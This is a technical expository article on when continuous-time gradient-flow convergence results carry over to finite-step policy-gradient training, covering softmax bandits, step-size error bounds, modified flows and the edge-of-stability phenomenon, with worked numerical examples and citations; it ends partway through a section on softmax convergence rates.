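# Gradient flow and finite-step policy gradients: when continuous-time convergence results hold for real training

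## Policy-gradient updates and their continuous-time limit

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to make high rewards more common. Its policy is a function with adjustable parameters θ that gives each available action a probability. Policy-gradient methods adjust θ directly by repeatedly estimating how the expected reward changes with each parameter and moving the parameters a small step in the direction of improvement. Developers use these methods to fine-tune language models on human preferences and on problems with checkable answers.

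In practice, each policy-gradient update changes the parameters by a finite step. Much of the theory instead studies gradient flow, an idealisation in which the steps are infinitely small and the parameters follow a smooth curve. Gradient flow is described by a differential equation, which is usually easier to analyse than a long sequence of finite steps, so theorists often prove convergence for the flow. Whether convergence also holds for finite steps depends on the step size, the noise in the gradient estimates and the details of the training procedure.

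### Policies and expected reward

The simplest setting is the bandit, a problem with a single state. The learner picks one of K actions, action a pays r(a), and the episode ends. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σₐ π_θ(a) r(a),

where π_θ(a) is the probability of action a. With two actions that pay 1 and 0, J equals the probability p of choosing the first.

A softmax policy turns arbitrary numbers, called logits, into probabilities:

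π_θ(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ_b exp(θ_b).

For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The policy is tabular if every action in every state has its own logit.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states. An action now earns a reward and also influences the next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The objective becomes

J(θ) = E[ Σᵢ γⁱ r(sᵢ, aᵢ) ],

where i counts the actions within an episode and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. Text generation is an example: the state is the prompt plus the tokens (word fragments) so far, and the action is the next token. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this case in two versions. In the realistic one a neural network computes the logits for each next token. In the tabular one every complete response to every prompt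 has its own logit, so each prompt becomes a bandit whose actions are whole responses.

### The policy gradient

Computing the gradient of J head-on would mean summing over every possible trajectory, that is, every sequence of states and actions. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way round this. For a trajectory τ with probability p_θ(τ) and total reward R(τ), the identity ∇p = p ∇log p turns the sum into an average over trajectories, which a learner can estimate by sampling. The logarithm of p_θ(τ) then splits into a term for the initial state, terms for the environment's transitions and terms for the policy's choices. Only the last kind depends on θ, which leaves

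∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σᵢ ∇log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) ].

The learner therefore needs no model of the environment.

The policy gradient theorem expresses the same gradient through the long-run worth of actions. Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s onward, and Q(s, a) the same quantity when the first action is a. Their difference A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage, measures how much better a is than the policy's average choice. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, who credit the theorem to Sutton and colleagues, write it as

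∇J(θ) = 1/(1−γ) · E_s[ Σₐ ∇π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a) ],

with s distributed according to the policy's discounted visits. For a tabular softmax policy in a bandit this reduces to

∂J/∂θₐ = π_θ(a) · (r(a) − J(θ)).

In the two-action example with p = ½, the gradient is +0.25 for the first logit and −0.25 for the second.

REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of the family, replaces the expectation with a sample. The version in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, plays out one trajectory and then applies

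θ ← θ + η Σᵢ γⁱ Gᵢ ∇log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ).

Here Gᵢ is the discounted reward from step i onward and η is the step size, or learning rate. When the two-action learner draws the first action, it earns 1, so the first logit rises by η(1 − p) and the second falls by the same amount. When it draws the second action, it earns 0 and neither logit changes. On average the first logit moves by ηp(1 − p), the same as a step along the true gradient, but at p = ½ each update is either twice that amount or zero.

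*Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) notes that the algorithms developers use most on language models descend from this one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of actions and takes several gradient steps on it. PPO weights each action by its estimated advantage and by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it clips that ratio to remove any gain from pushing it far from 1. It usually needs a second network to estimate V. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that group relative policy optimization (GRPO) omits this network and instead compares responses to the same prompt with one another. In the basic version from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, a response's advantage is its reward minus the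 group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 16 of 64 responses earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

### From finite steps to gradient flow

With the exact gradient in place of a sampled one, step k of the basic algorithm is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η∇J(θₖ).

Subtracting θₖ and dividing by η gives

(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)/η = ∇J(θₖ).

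The left-hand side is a change in position divided by a short interval. As η goes to zero it becomes a derivative, and the update becomes the differential equation of gradient flow:

dθ/dt = ∇J(θ).

Applying Euler's method to gradient flow gives exactly the policy-gradient update. Euler's method, the most basic numerical scheme for differential equations, follows the current slope in a straight line for a time η, evaluates the slope again, and repeats. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, build their analysis on this identity, writing it for a loss to minimise, which only reverses the sign. They can then treat the gap between practice and flow as the error of a numerical method, for which there is a long-established theory. *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2023) also considers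 higher-order schemes, each of which turns a flow into a different learning algorithm.

The variable t is flow time, the sum of the step sizes so far. After k steps of size η, it equals kη, so 1,000 steps of size 0.01 and 100,000 steps of size 0.0001 both cover a flow time of 10. Comparing a run with the flow means comparing θₖ with θ(kη). Flow time does not measure computation, since the run with smaller steps needs a hundred times as many gradient evaluations.

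The gradient flow for a two-action bandit can be solved exactly. If x is the better action's logit minus the other's, the policy picks the better action with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Under the flow, dx/dt = 2p(1 − p), so starting from equal logits, x + sinh x = t. At t = 1, p is 0.620. A single Euler step of size 1 from the same start gives 0.622.

### Why reward never falls along the flow

Gradient flow owes much of its appeal to one line of calculus. By the chain rule, reward changes along the flow at the rate

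dJ/dt = ∇J · dθ/dt = ∇J · ∇J = ‖∇J‖².

A squared length cannot be negative, so expected reward never falls as long as J is differentiable. In the two-action example, it rises at the rate 2p²(1 − p)². The identity does not guarantee a good final policy, because reward also stops rising wherever the gradient is zero and can rise very slowly where the gradient is small.

A finite step has no such guarantee, because the gradient gives the slope only at the starting point, and the slope may change during the step. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) note in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that, for policy updates in general, a first-order approximation ensures that a sufficiently small step helps but doesn't indicate how small it must be.

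In a simple example, a policy with one parameter θ answers two equally common questions, earning a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It answers yes to the first with probability σ(10θ) and to the second with probability σ(10θ − 4), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The correct answers are yes to the first and no to the second. At θ = 0, the expected reward is 0.74 and its gradient is about 1.16. Gradient flow from there converges to θ = 0.2, where the expected reward reaches its maximum of 0.88. A single gradient step of size 0.1 from θ = 0 raises the expected reward to 0.85. A step of size 0.5 in the same direction overshoots to θ = 0.58, where the policy almost always answers yes to the first question and usually answers yes to the second, so the expected reward drops to 0.57.

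What separates the two steps is curvature. If β, the smoothness constant, bounds how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move, then

J(θ + η∇J) ≥ J(θ) + η(1 − βη/2) ‖∇J‖².

The bracket is positive when η is below 2/β, so the reward cannot fall at such steps. In the two-question example β is about 8, so the bound covers steps up to 0.25. For softmax bandits with rewards between 0 and 1, Mei and colleagues prove that β is at most 5/2 and use η = 2/5, so each step raises the reward by at least ‖∇J‖²/5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-action bandit, an exact-gradient step of any size raises the reward because it raises p.

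### What the limit leaves out

The limit most obviously removes the step size, and with it any possibility of overshooting. Razin and colleagues justify their use of gradient flow by the small learning rates common in fine-tuning on human preferences. *DeepSeekMath* reports a rate of 10⁻⁶. Whether such a rate is small enough depends on the curvature, since the bound above depends on the product βη. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that even slight changes in parameters can substantially alter a policy and its performance. The factor of 10 inside the two-question policy makes it this sensitive. Without that factor, the curvature would be a hundred times smaller and a step of 0.5 would be harmless.

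The limit also removes sampling noise if the errors are independent and have bounded variance, though most flow analyses assume exact gradients from the start. A run that covers flow time t takes t/η steps. Each step contributes an error proportional to η, and the errors partly cancel, so their total has a typical size proportional to √(ηt), which goes to zero as η does with t fixed. Real runs have a finite η and estimate each gradient from a limited sample, such as the 64 responses per question in *DeepSeekMath*. Razin and colleagues list exact gradients among their simplifications, along with the tabular policies in some of their theorems, and test the implications on ordinary language models with sampled gradients.

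The choice of starting algorithm also leaves out two features of practical training. First, training software seldom applies the raw gradient. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* recommends Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. As the learning rate shrinks, Adam follows a different differential equation from gradient flow, and kη no longer measures the flow time defined here. Second, gradient flow evaluates ∇J at the current policy at every instant, whereas PPO takes several passes over actions chosen by an earlier version of the policy. The gap between the earlier and current policies closes as η goes to zero with the number of passes fixed, but at ordinary step sizes the later updates use stale data. *DeepSeekMath*, by contrast, made only one update after each round of sampling.

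### Learning time and physical time

"Continuous-time reinforcement learning" often refers to a different subject, in which the environment changes continuously, like a moving robot or a financial market, and t is physical time in seconds or days. In gradient flow, t measures the progress of learning, and the environment can have discrete turns, as in a card game.

Both subjects use Euler's method, which adds to the confusion. In *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the Euler step h discretises the trajectory of the physical system, and the paper bounds the resulting error in the gradient by a multiple of h. This error comes from simulating the environment in discrete steps, so it would remain even if learning followed the gradient flow exactly. *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (Hernandez, Qing and colleagues, 2026) has both kinds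 of time in one problem, with t for the physical system and τ for learning. Its convergence theorem for finite updates discretises τ and leaves t continuous.

### Three senses of carrying over

A result about gradient flow can carry over to finite steps in three senses. First, the steps can follow the same path as the flow. Elkabetz and Cohen formalize this by requiring ‖θₖ − θ(kη)‖ ≤ ε at every step up to a chosen flow time. Second, the steps can improve the policy at the same rate, so the gap to the best possible reward shrinks in the same way as flow time grows. Mei and colleagues prove a gap of order 1/k after k softmax steps with exact gradients, and they cite Walton's proof of the same order for the continuous version. Third, the steps can reach the same final policy, whatever path they take.

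A result about the path covers every intermediate point, one about the rate covers only the reward, and one about the final policy covers only the limit, so one can hold when another fails. In the two-action bandit, one exact-gradient step of size 10 from equal logits takes p to 0.993, while the flow has reached only 0.936 at t = 10, so the step has left the path. Yet both processes approach p = 1, and the shortfall 1 − p eventually behaves like 1/(2t) in both.

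For policies with a reward bonus for randomness, Hernandez and colleagues prove that the flow closes the gap to the optimum exponentially. Their finite updates keep a matching geometric factor, but are guaranteed to reach only a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size includes a term proportional to the step size. In the two-question example, a step size of 0.5 prevents the updates from converging to the best value, θ = 0.2, where the flow comes to rest. Near that value, each update multiplies the remaining error by about −3, so the parameter jumps from side to side and moves further away.

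## How closely finite steps follow the flow

For a quadratic objective with one parameter, we can calculate the step size at which the updates begin to diverge even though the flow converges. Extending this calculation to any smooth objective gives the general conditions under which finite steps follow the flow.

### A quadratic example

Close to a maximum, most smooth objectives resemble an upside-down parabola. Take J(θ) = −λθ²/2, which has its maximum at θ = 0 and curvature λ > 0. The gradient is −λθ, so gradient flow gives

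θ(t) = exp(−λt) θ(0),

while k steps of size η give

θₖ = (1 − ηλ)ᵏ θ₀.

The flow converges to 0 for every positive λ, but the behaviour of the steps depends on the product ηλ. The following values are for a start at θ = 1.

| ηλ | Multiplier per step | θ after ten steps | Flow at the same flow time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.349 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
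| 2.1 | −1.1 | 2.59 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At ηλ = 0.1, the steps stay close to the flow. At ηλ = 1, the first step lands exactly on the maximum. At ηλ = 1.9, each step overshoots the maximum but lands 10% closer to it, so the parameter converges to the same point as the flow, but by a different path and far more slowly in flow time. At ηλ = 2.1, each step overshoots and lands 10% further away, so the parameter diverges. The boundary between convergence and divergence is ηλ = 2, or a curvature of 2/η. In the two-question example, a step size of 0.5 gives ηλ of about 4, so the updates diverge.

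A quadratic in several parameters has a separate curvature along each principal direction, and the largest curvature limits the step size. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with curvatures of 20 and 1. Gradient descent converges in both directions with a step size of 0.09, but diverges in the steeper direction with a step size of 0.11. At 0.09, the error in the shallower direction shrinks by only 9% per step.

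### The error over a fixed flow time

For a general objective, the comparison starts with a single step. The velocity of the flow is ∇J. By the chain rule its acceleration is H∇J, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. A Taylor expansion then gives

θ(t + η) = θ(t) + η∇J + (η²/2) H∇J + terms of order η³.

A gradient step from the same point reproduces only the first two terms. If M bounds the length of H∇J along the flow, one step differs from the flow by at most η²M/2. In the quadratic example with λ = 1 and η = 0.1, this bound is 0.005. The first step ends at 0.9 and the flow at 0.9048, a gap of about 0.0048.

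Each later step adds an error of its own and also starts from a point that is already off the flow. Write eₖ for the distance ‖θₖ − θ(kη)‖. Let L be a bound on how fast the gradient changes, such as the smoothness constant β. One step can then stretch an existing gap by a factor of at most 1 + ηL, so

eₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 + ηL) eₖ + η²M/2.

Starting from e₀ = 0, summing the geometric series and using 1 + ηL ≤ exp(ηL) gives, for every step up to flow time T,

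eₖ ≤ (ηM/2L)(exp(LT) − 1).

For fixed T, the bound is proportional to η because halving the step size cuts the error of each step to a quarter but doubles the number of steps. In the quadratic example at T = 1, reducing η from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the actual error from 0.0192 to 0.0094.

For a fixed step size η, the bound grows exponentially in T, so it gives no information about the limit as T goes to infinity. Keeping the bound below a given tolerance requires η to shrink like exp(−LT), and no single positive η is small enough for every T. A convergence theorem for the flow describes the limit as t goes to infinity, so the bound alone cannot extend the theorem to a fixed step size.

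### Where errors fade and where they grow

The bound grows exponentially because it assumes the worst case, in which every step stretches the existing gap. In the quadratic example, each step shrinks the existing gap. At T = 10 with η = 0.1, the bound is about 1,100, but the steps and the flow are only 0.00002 apart because both have almost reached zero.

The same contraction occurs wherever J curves downward in every direction. If all its downward curvatures lie between μ and β, with μ > 0, and η is at most 1/β, then a gradient step brings any two points closer by a factor of at least 1 − ημ. The recursion becomes

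eₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ημ) eₖ + η²M/2,

and the error never exceeds ηM/(2μ), however long training lasts. Old errors fade as quickly as new ones arrive. Where J curves upward in some direction, as it does near a saddle point, the flow itself carries neighbouring points apart, and a small early error can grow.

Elkabetz and Cohen turn this into a condition on the step size. Let m(t) be the largest upward curvature of J within a distance ε of the flow at time t, taken as negative if J curves downward in every direction there. Let β bound the size of all curvatures and B the length of the gradient in the same neighbourhood. If the steps and the flow start together, the steps stay within ε of the flow up to time T as long as, for every t up to T,

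η < ε / (βB · I(t)), where I(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(∫ₛᵗ m(r) dr) ds.

The step size needed to stay close to the flow depends on the sign of m. If m stays below a negative constant, a single step size works for all T. If m is zero, the permitted step size shrinks like 1/T. If m is a positive constant, the permitted step size shrinks exponentially in T, and Elkabetz and Cohen construct an example in which steps of any larger order leave the flow.

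They then argue that deep networks usually avoid the worst case. If the parameters can take any values, the loss of a network with three or more layers can have arbitrarily unfavourable curvature, because one layer's weights can be huge while another's are tiny. Gradient flow that starts near zero keeps the layers' weights balanced, which rules out such combinations. Along these paths, the unfavourable curvature is moderate at first and disappears as the network fits the data. The argument covers activation functions such as the rectified linear unit, whose output scales in proportion to its input.

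A convergence proof for the flow can lead to a finite-step result if it also gives the time the flow needs to come within a chosen tolerance of the optimum. One can then choose a step size small enough to keep gradient descent near the flow until that time. Elkabetz and Cohen use this approach for deep linear networks (networks without nonlinear activations) trained on a regression task. They prove that gradient descent gets within any chosen tolerance of the global minimum from almost every random start of a suitable kind. For three layers, their formula requires a step size of at most about 2 × 10⁻²¹.

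Their experiments suggest that much larger steps also stay close to the flow. On three-layer networks that classify handwritten digits, they compared a step size of 0.001 with step sizes 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller. At equal flow times, the training loss and the parameters barely differed. The theorem therefore requires far smaller steps than these networks need, although the experiments cover only a simple supervised task.

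The curvature argument also holds only if the loss is convex in the network's outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. Expected reward is maximized, so it would have to be concave in those outputs, and it is not. In the two-action bandit, J is convex in the logit difference whenever the better action has a probability below ½. Two slightly different policies that both favour the worse action therefore move apart under the flow, and their logits get closer again only after the better action becomes more likely.

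### Progress without following the path

A different argument ignores the path and tracks only the reward. Let g(s) = J(θ + s∇J(θ)) be the reward part of the way through a step. Its slope is the inner product of the gradient at that point with the gradient at the start. These two gradients differ by at most βs‖∇J‖, so

g′(s) ≥ (1 − βs) ‖∇J‖².

Integrating from s = 0 to s = η gives the ascent lemma, the lower bound from the previous section. Each step raises the reward by at least η(1 − βη/2) ‖∇J‖². As long as η is below 2/β, errors relative to the flow do not matter, because the lemma applies again from wherever the last step ended. In the quadratic example at ηλ = 1.9, each step overshoots the maximum but still removes 19% of the shortfall in reward.

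The lemma also works over unlimited time. If the reward cannot exceed J_max, adding up the gains over K steps gives

η(1 − βη/2) Σₖ ‖∇J(θₖ)‖² ≤ J_max − J(θ₀).

The right-hand side is fixed, so the gradients tend to zero. At η = 1/β, the smallest squared gradient norm among the first K steps is at most 2β(J_max − J(θ₀))/K.

A convergence rate requires one more ingredient, a guarantee that the gradient is large whenever the reward is far from its maximum. The standard version is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, ‖∇J‖² ≥ 2μ(J_max − J). Under gradient flow it makes the shortfall decay at least as fast as exp(−2μt). Combined with the ascent lemma, it makes each finite step multiply the shortfall by at most

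1 − 2μη(1 − βη/2).

At very small η, this matches the flow's rate. At η = 1/β, the guaranteed rate per unit of flow time is about half the flow's. Flow proofs that use an inequality of this type therefore often have a finite-step counterpart, even though the steps may follow a different path from the flow.

Neither inequality determines which of several equally good solutions the steps reach. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) studies a model with two parameters whose best solutions form a curve. If its data values are set to 1 and its loss is rewritten as a reward, the objective is J(a, b) = −(1 − ab)²/2, and every point with ab = 1 is optimal. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so from (2, 0) it ends at about (2.06, 0.49). An identity derived in *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) for objectives that depend only on the product of two parameters implies that each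 step of size η multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(1 − ab)². Steps of size 0.3 from (2, 0) therefore end at about (1.97, 0.51), although the reward rises at every step.

### A corrected flow for small steps

The leading error term determines the direction of this drift. Since a step omits (η²/2)H∇J, one can look for a slightly different flow that omits it too. Adding a correction ηf₁ to the velocity changes the flow's position after time η by η²f₁, to leading order. This cancels the unwanted term if

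f₁ = −½H∇J = −¼∇‖∇J‖².

To the next order, then, finite steps follow the gradient flow of a modified objective,

J − (η/4)‖∇J‖².

Barrett and Dherin derive this result for a loss, so the extra term has a plus sign. A single step differs from the modified flow by order η³ and from the original flow by order η². For the quadratic with ηλ = 0.1, ten steps reach 0.349, while the modified flow gives 0.350 and the original flow gives 0.368.

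The extra term penalises steep regions. In the two-parameter model the squared gradient is (1 − ab)²(a² + b²), so the penalty favours smaller values of a² + b². The finite steps above ended with a smaller value than the flow. On the curve of best solutions, a² + b² is also the curvature, so larger steps lead to flatter solutions. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it does not move the best solutions. Barrett and Dherin point out that it also does not help the steps escape a merely local optimum.

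The approximation requires a smooth objective and a moderate step size. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) notes that the derivation implicitly assumes the gradient is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near the current parameters. Barrett and Dherin give an upper limit on the step size, proportional to the radius of the region where this holds and inversely proportional to the largest gradient there. They consider it difficult to compute the exact limit for the first correction alone.

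For the quadratic, a flow that shrinks θ at the rate −ln(1 − ηλ)/η reproduces the steps exactly. Expanding the logarithm in powers of ηλ gives the original flow as the first term and the corrections as the later terms. The expansion fails once ηλ reaches 1. Above that value, θ changes sign at every step, which a one-parameter flow can never do because it would have to pass through θ = 0, where its velocity is zero. At ηλ = 2.1, the flow with the first correction converges faster than the original flow, but the steps diverge.

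In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) measured how much the correction helps on an image-classification network with η = 0.01. While the curvature was below 2/η, the modified flow stayed visibly closer to the steps than the original flow, which was already a good approximation. After the curvature reached 2/η, both flows drifted far from the steps.

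Their result also makes it harder to interpret an experiment by Barrett and Dherin, who added the gradient penalty explicitly, saw test accuracy improve, and took this as support for a similar benefit from the implicit penalty. An explicit penalty changes the stability threshold. In a run by Cohen, Damian and colleagues, it held the curvature at about 78 instead of 200. This reduction in curvature could explain the improvement in accuracy without the modified flow.

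### The edge of stability

Both the ascent lemma and the close match with the flow depend on curvature staying below 2/η. For a neural network, this curvature changes during training. Its largest value at the current parameters, called the sharpness, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss (−J for policy gradients).

In 2021, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues reported that ordinary training does not stay within the limit. They trained networks by gradient descent on the whole training set, which removes sampling noise. The sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η. At η = 0.01 it reached the threshold of 200, and the parameters began to oscillate along the steepest direction, as the quadratic example predicts. The oscillations grew until the loss spiked, about 215 steps after the sharpness crossed the threshold. Training continued without diverging, with the sharpness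 hovering around 2/η and the loss falling unevenly over the long run. They named this regime the edge of stability.

Training with a step size small enough to avoid the edge is possible but slow. In one comparison, training a network took 3,700 steps with a step size that kept the sharpness below the threshold, and 1,000 steps with a larger one. On a standard image-recognition network, the sharpness under gradient flow rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, so staying below the threshold throughout would require η below about 0.0009.

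Cohen, Damian and colleagues explain why the swings do not run away, building on earlier work by Damian and colleagues. Suppose the parameters oscillate around a point θ̄ with displacement x along the steepest direction u. Expanding the gradient of the loss to one order beyond the quadratic gives

−∇J(θ̄ + xu) ≈ −∇J(θ̄) + xSu + (x²/2)∇S,

where S is the sharpness. The middle term causes the oscillation and averages to zero as x changes sign. The last term keeps its sign, so each descent step also takes a small step down the gradient of the sharpness. When the oscillations grow, this effect strengthens and pushes the sharpness back below 2/η, after which the oscillations shrink.

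Averaging over the oscillations produces a differential equation that the paper calls a central flow. With one direction at the threshold, it is

dθ/dt = ∇J − (v/2)∇S,

where v is the variance of the oscillations. Its value follows from the requirement that the sharpness stay at 2/η. Below the threshold v is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. For a vision transformer (an image-processing network) trained with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. From then on, the distance between the steps and gradient flow grew large, while the central flow stayed close to the steps.

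The derivation is informal and supported by experiments. The central flow is less accurate for cross-entropy loss, particularly late in training, and for networks with less smooth activation functions. It also assumes that gradients are computed on all the data. Within these limits, the central flow describes large steps with a differential equation, but that equation contains η and is not the gradient flow of J, so a theorem about the gradient flow would need a new proof to apply to it.

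In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three kinds of image classifier for 200,000 steps at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1. They used plain gradient steps and several forms of momentum, which adds a running sum of past gradients to each update. At low learning rates, runs with different optimisers had almost the same curves of loss and sharpness when plotted against flow time. The curves separated near the edge of stability, and beyond it the final sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate.

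One of their measurements for plain gradient steps was half the relative change in the gradient from one step to the next, which is also the size of the leading error term, (η²/2)H∇J, relative to the step. It exceeded 1% as the runs approached the edge. The agreement at the lowest learning rates is weak evidence for the flow as a model of useful training, because 200,000 plain steps of size 10⁻⁷ cover a flow time of only 0.02 and the loss hardly falls. Intermediate rates provide stronger evidence, because the curves still coincided there and the loss dropped quickly.

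Gan proves convergence at the edge for the two-parameter objectives mentioned above. The steps may start where the sharpness is slightly above 2/η, provided that the loss ℓ satisfies 3(ℓ‴)² > ℓ⁗ℓ″ at its minimum and η is small enough. Binary cross-entropy, a common classification loss, meets the condition on ℓ. The parameters first settle into an oscillation that nearly repeats every two steps, which shrinks as they drift towards flatter solutions. They converge to a point where the sharpness is below 2/η by an amount proportional to η. Convergence therefore does not require the classical limit to hold, although the proof covers only two parameters and starting points near a minimum.

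*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) argues that the sharpness of the full loss can be misleading when each step uses a small batch, since every batch has its own gradient and Hessian. It uses batch sharpness, which measures curvature along the sampled update direction. Policy-gradient training also uses samples, so full-loss sharpness below 2/η would not by itself establish that the training is stable.

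### Measurements in reinforcement learning

In *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca (2023) measured sharpness in two value-based algorithms, DQN and C51, on simplified Atari games. DQN trains a network to predict Q(s, a) and selects the action with the highest prediction. C51 predicts a probability distribution over the discounted reward instead of its average. Both algorithms train on losses that measure prediction error, so unlike policy gradient methods, they don't follow the gradient of expected reward.

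For gradient descent with learning rate η and momentum coefficient m, the stability threshold is (2 + 2m)/η. When DQN learned from a fixed set of one million recorded transitions, its sharpness rose to this threshold and fluctuated around it, and the loss became less stable. This happened whether the transitions came from a trained agent, a trained agent that took random actions 30% of the time, or the final part of an agent's training. When DQN collected its own experience as it learned, the sharpness levelled off below the threshold, but the loss still became unstable.

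C51 showed no clear edge of stability. Its sharpness usually stayed below the threshold on recorded data, but rose far above it when C51 collected its own data, and training was difficult. The contrast suggests that the loss function and the changing data both matter, but the experiments cover only two simple games and exclude adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Instability in the loss did not always appear in the agent's reward.

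Evidence on policy gradients is more indirect. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) computed the Hessian's 100 highest-curvature directions at intervals during training with algorithms including PPO. A substantial fraction of the gradient lay along those directions, though how much varied with the algorithm, the task and the stage of training. Updates therefore tend to move parameters along directions of high curvature, where overshooting is most likely. Determining whether they do overshoot would require comparing the curvature with 2/η.

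Such a comparison is hard to find for policy-gradient training of language models. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a formula for the curvature of the objective along a proposed update. Each sampled token contributes its advantage times the difference between the squared first-order change in its log-probability and the average of that square over all tokens the policy might have produced. A token therefore contributes a lot to the curvature when its advantage is large and its probability is unusually sensitive to the update.

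*Flat-RLVR* (2026) derives a related Hessian for a simplified version of GRPO that treats each response as a single action and assumes the policy has barely moved since sampling. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) uses "sharpness" more loosely, linking it to the size of the gradient and the model's confidence in each token. Reducing sharpness in this sense need not reduce the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

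One obstacle is that sharpness is hard to compute for large models. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes the full Hessian spectrum of a billion-parameter model as infeasible to compute, and instead estimates sharpness from the effect of perturbing the parameters. The estimate closely tracked the true sharpness throughout pretraining of Pythia-14m, a language model small enough to check directly. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) measures a generalised sharpness adapted to the Muon optimiser, using a search that may miss the true maximum. Both papers study next-token prediction or supervised fine-tuning, whose losses differ from expected reward.

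Theory also does not establish how close policy-gradient training comes to the edge of stability. In a tabular softmax bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound β ≤ 5/2 keeps exact-gradient updates with step sizes below 0.8 from reaching the edge. A neural policy has no comparable universal bound, because its curvature also depends on how strongly each parameter affects the logits. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ puts the threshold for plain gradient steps at a sharpness of two million, but we cannot tell how far below that a fine-tuning run operates without measuring its sharpness.

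## Softmax policy gradient with exact gradients

For softmax bandits, the smoothness bound guarantees that exact-gradient updates with a step size below 0.8 raise the reward. Tabular softmax policies also converge at much larger step sizes, but can take extremely long. How long depends mostly on how improbable the best action becomes during training.

In a bandit, where actions are often called arms, gradient flow moves each logit at the rate

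dθ(a)/dt = π(a) (r(a) − J).

The second factor is the arm's advantage, so an arm's logit rises if its reward is above the current average and falls if it is below. The first factor is the arm's probability, so the logit of an improbable arm changes slowly, however good the arm is. If an arm has an advantage of 0.5, its logit rises at a rate of 0.25 when its probability is ½, but at only 0.0005 when its probability is 0.001.

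### Two arms

The first section solved the two-armed flow for equal starting logits and rewards of 1 and 0. For any start and any reward gap Δ, let δ be the better arm's logit minus the other's and p the better arm's probability. Then

dδ/dt = 2p(1 − p)Δ = Δ/(1 + cosh δ).

Multiplying by 1 + cosh δ and integrating from a starting value δ₀ gives

δ + sinh δ = δ₀ + sinh δ₀ + Δt.

For large t, sinh δ is close to exp(δ)/2, so exp(δ) is about 2Δt and the worse arm's probability is about 1/(2Δt). The shortfall in reward is Δ times that probability, or about 1/(2t). The gap Δ cancels because a smaller gap slows learning but also reduces the reward lost on each wrong choice.

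The same formula implies that if the better arm starts with a small probability p₀, the flow takes about 1/(2p₀Δ) units of time to raise it to ½. With Δ = 1, this takes about 54 units from p₀ = 0.01 and about 500,000 from p₀ = 10⁻⁶.

A finite step of size η adds ηΔ/(1 + cosh δ) to δ. From δ = 0 with Δ = 1, one step of size 20 gives δ = 10, while the flow reaches only about 3.5 by t = 20. The step goes further because it keeps the initial speed, whereas the flow slows down as δ grows. Both policies favour the better arm, with probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.97. A step can't overshoot the maximum here, as it could with the quadratic in the previous section, because this objective has no maximum at any finite δ.

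The first step of size 20 takes δ to 10, which the flow reaches only at t ≈ 11,000. This puts the iterates about 11,000 units of flow time ahead. The next step moves δ by only 0.0018. From δ = 10 onward, the gradient changes so little within a step that the iterates closely follow the flow, apart from this head start. Their shortfall is about 1/(2(t + 11,000)), compared with 1/(2t) for the flow, and the ratio of the two tends to 1.

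### Why the shortfall falls as 1/t

With more than two arms the flow has no such simple formula, and proofs of convergence use a weaker relative of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Let a* be the best arm, J* its reward and D = J* − J the shortfall. Mei and colleagues show that

‖∇J‖ ≥ π(a*) D.

The proof uses only the gradient's component for a*, which is π(a*)(r(a*) − J) = π(a*)D. A vector is at least as long as any of its components, so the gradient's norm is at least π(a*)D.

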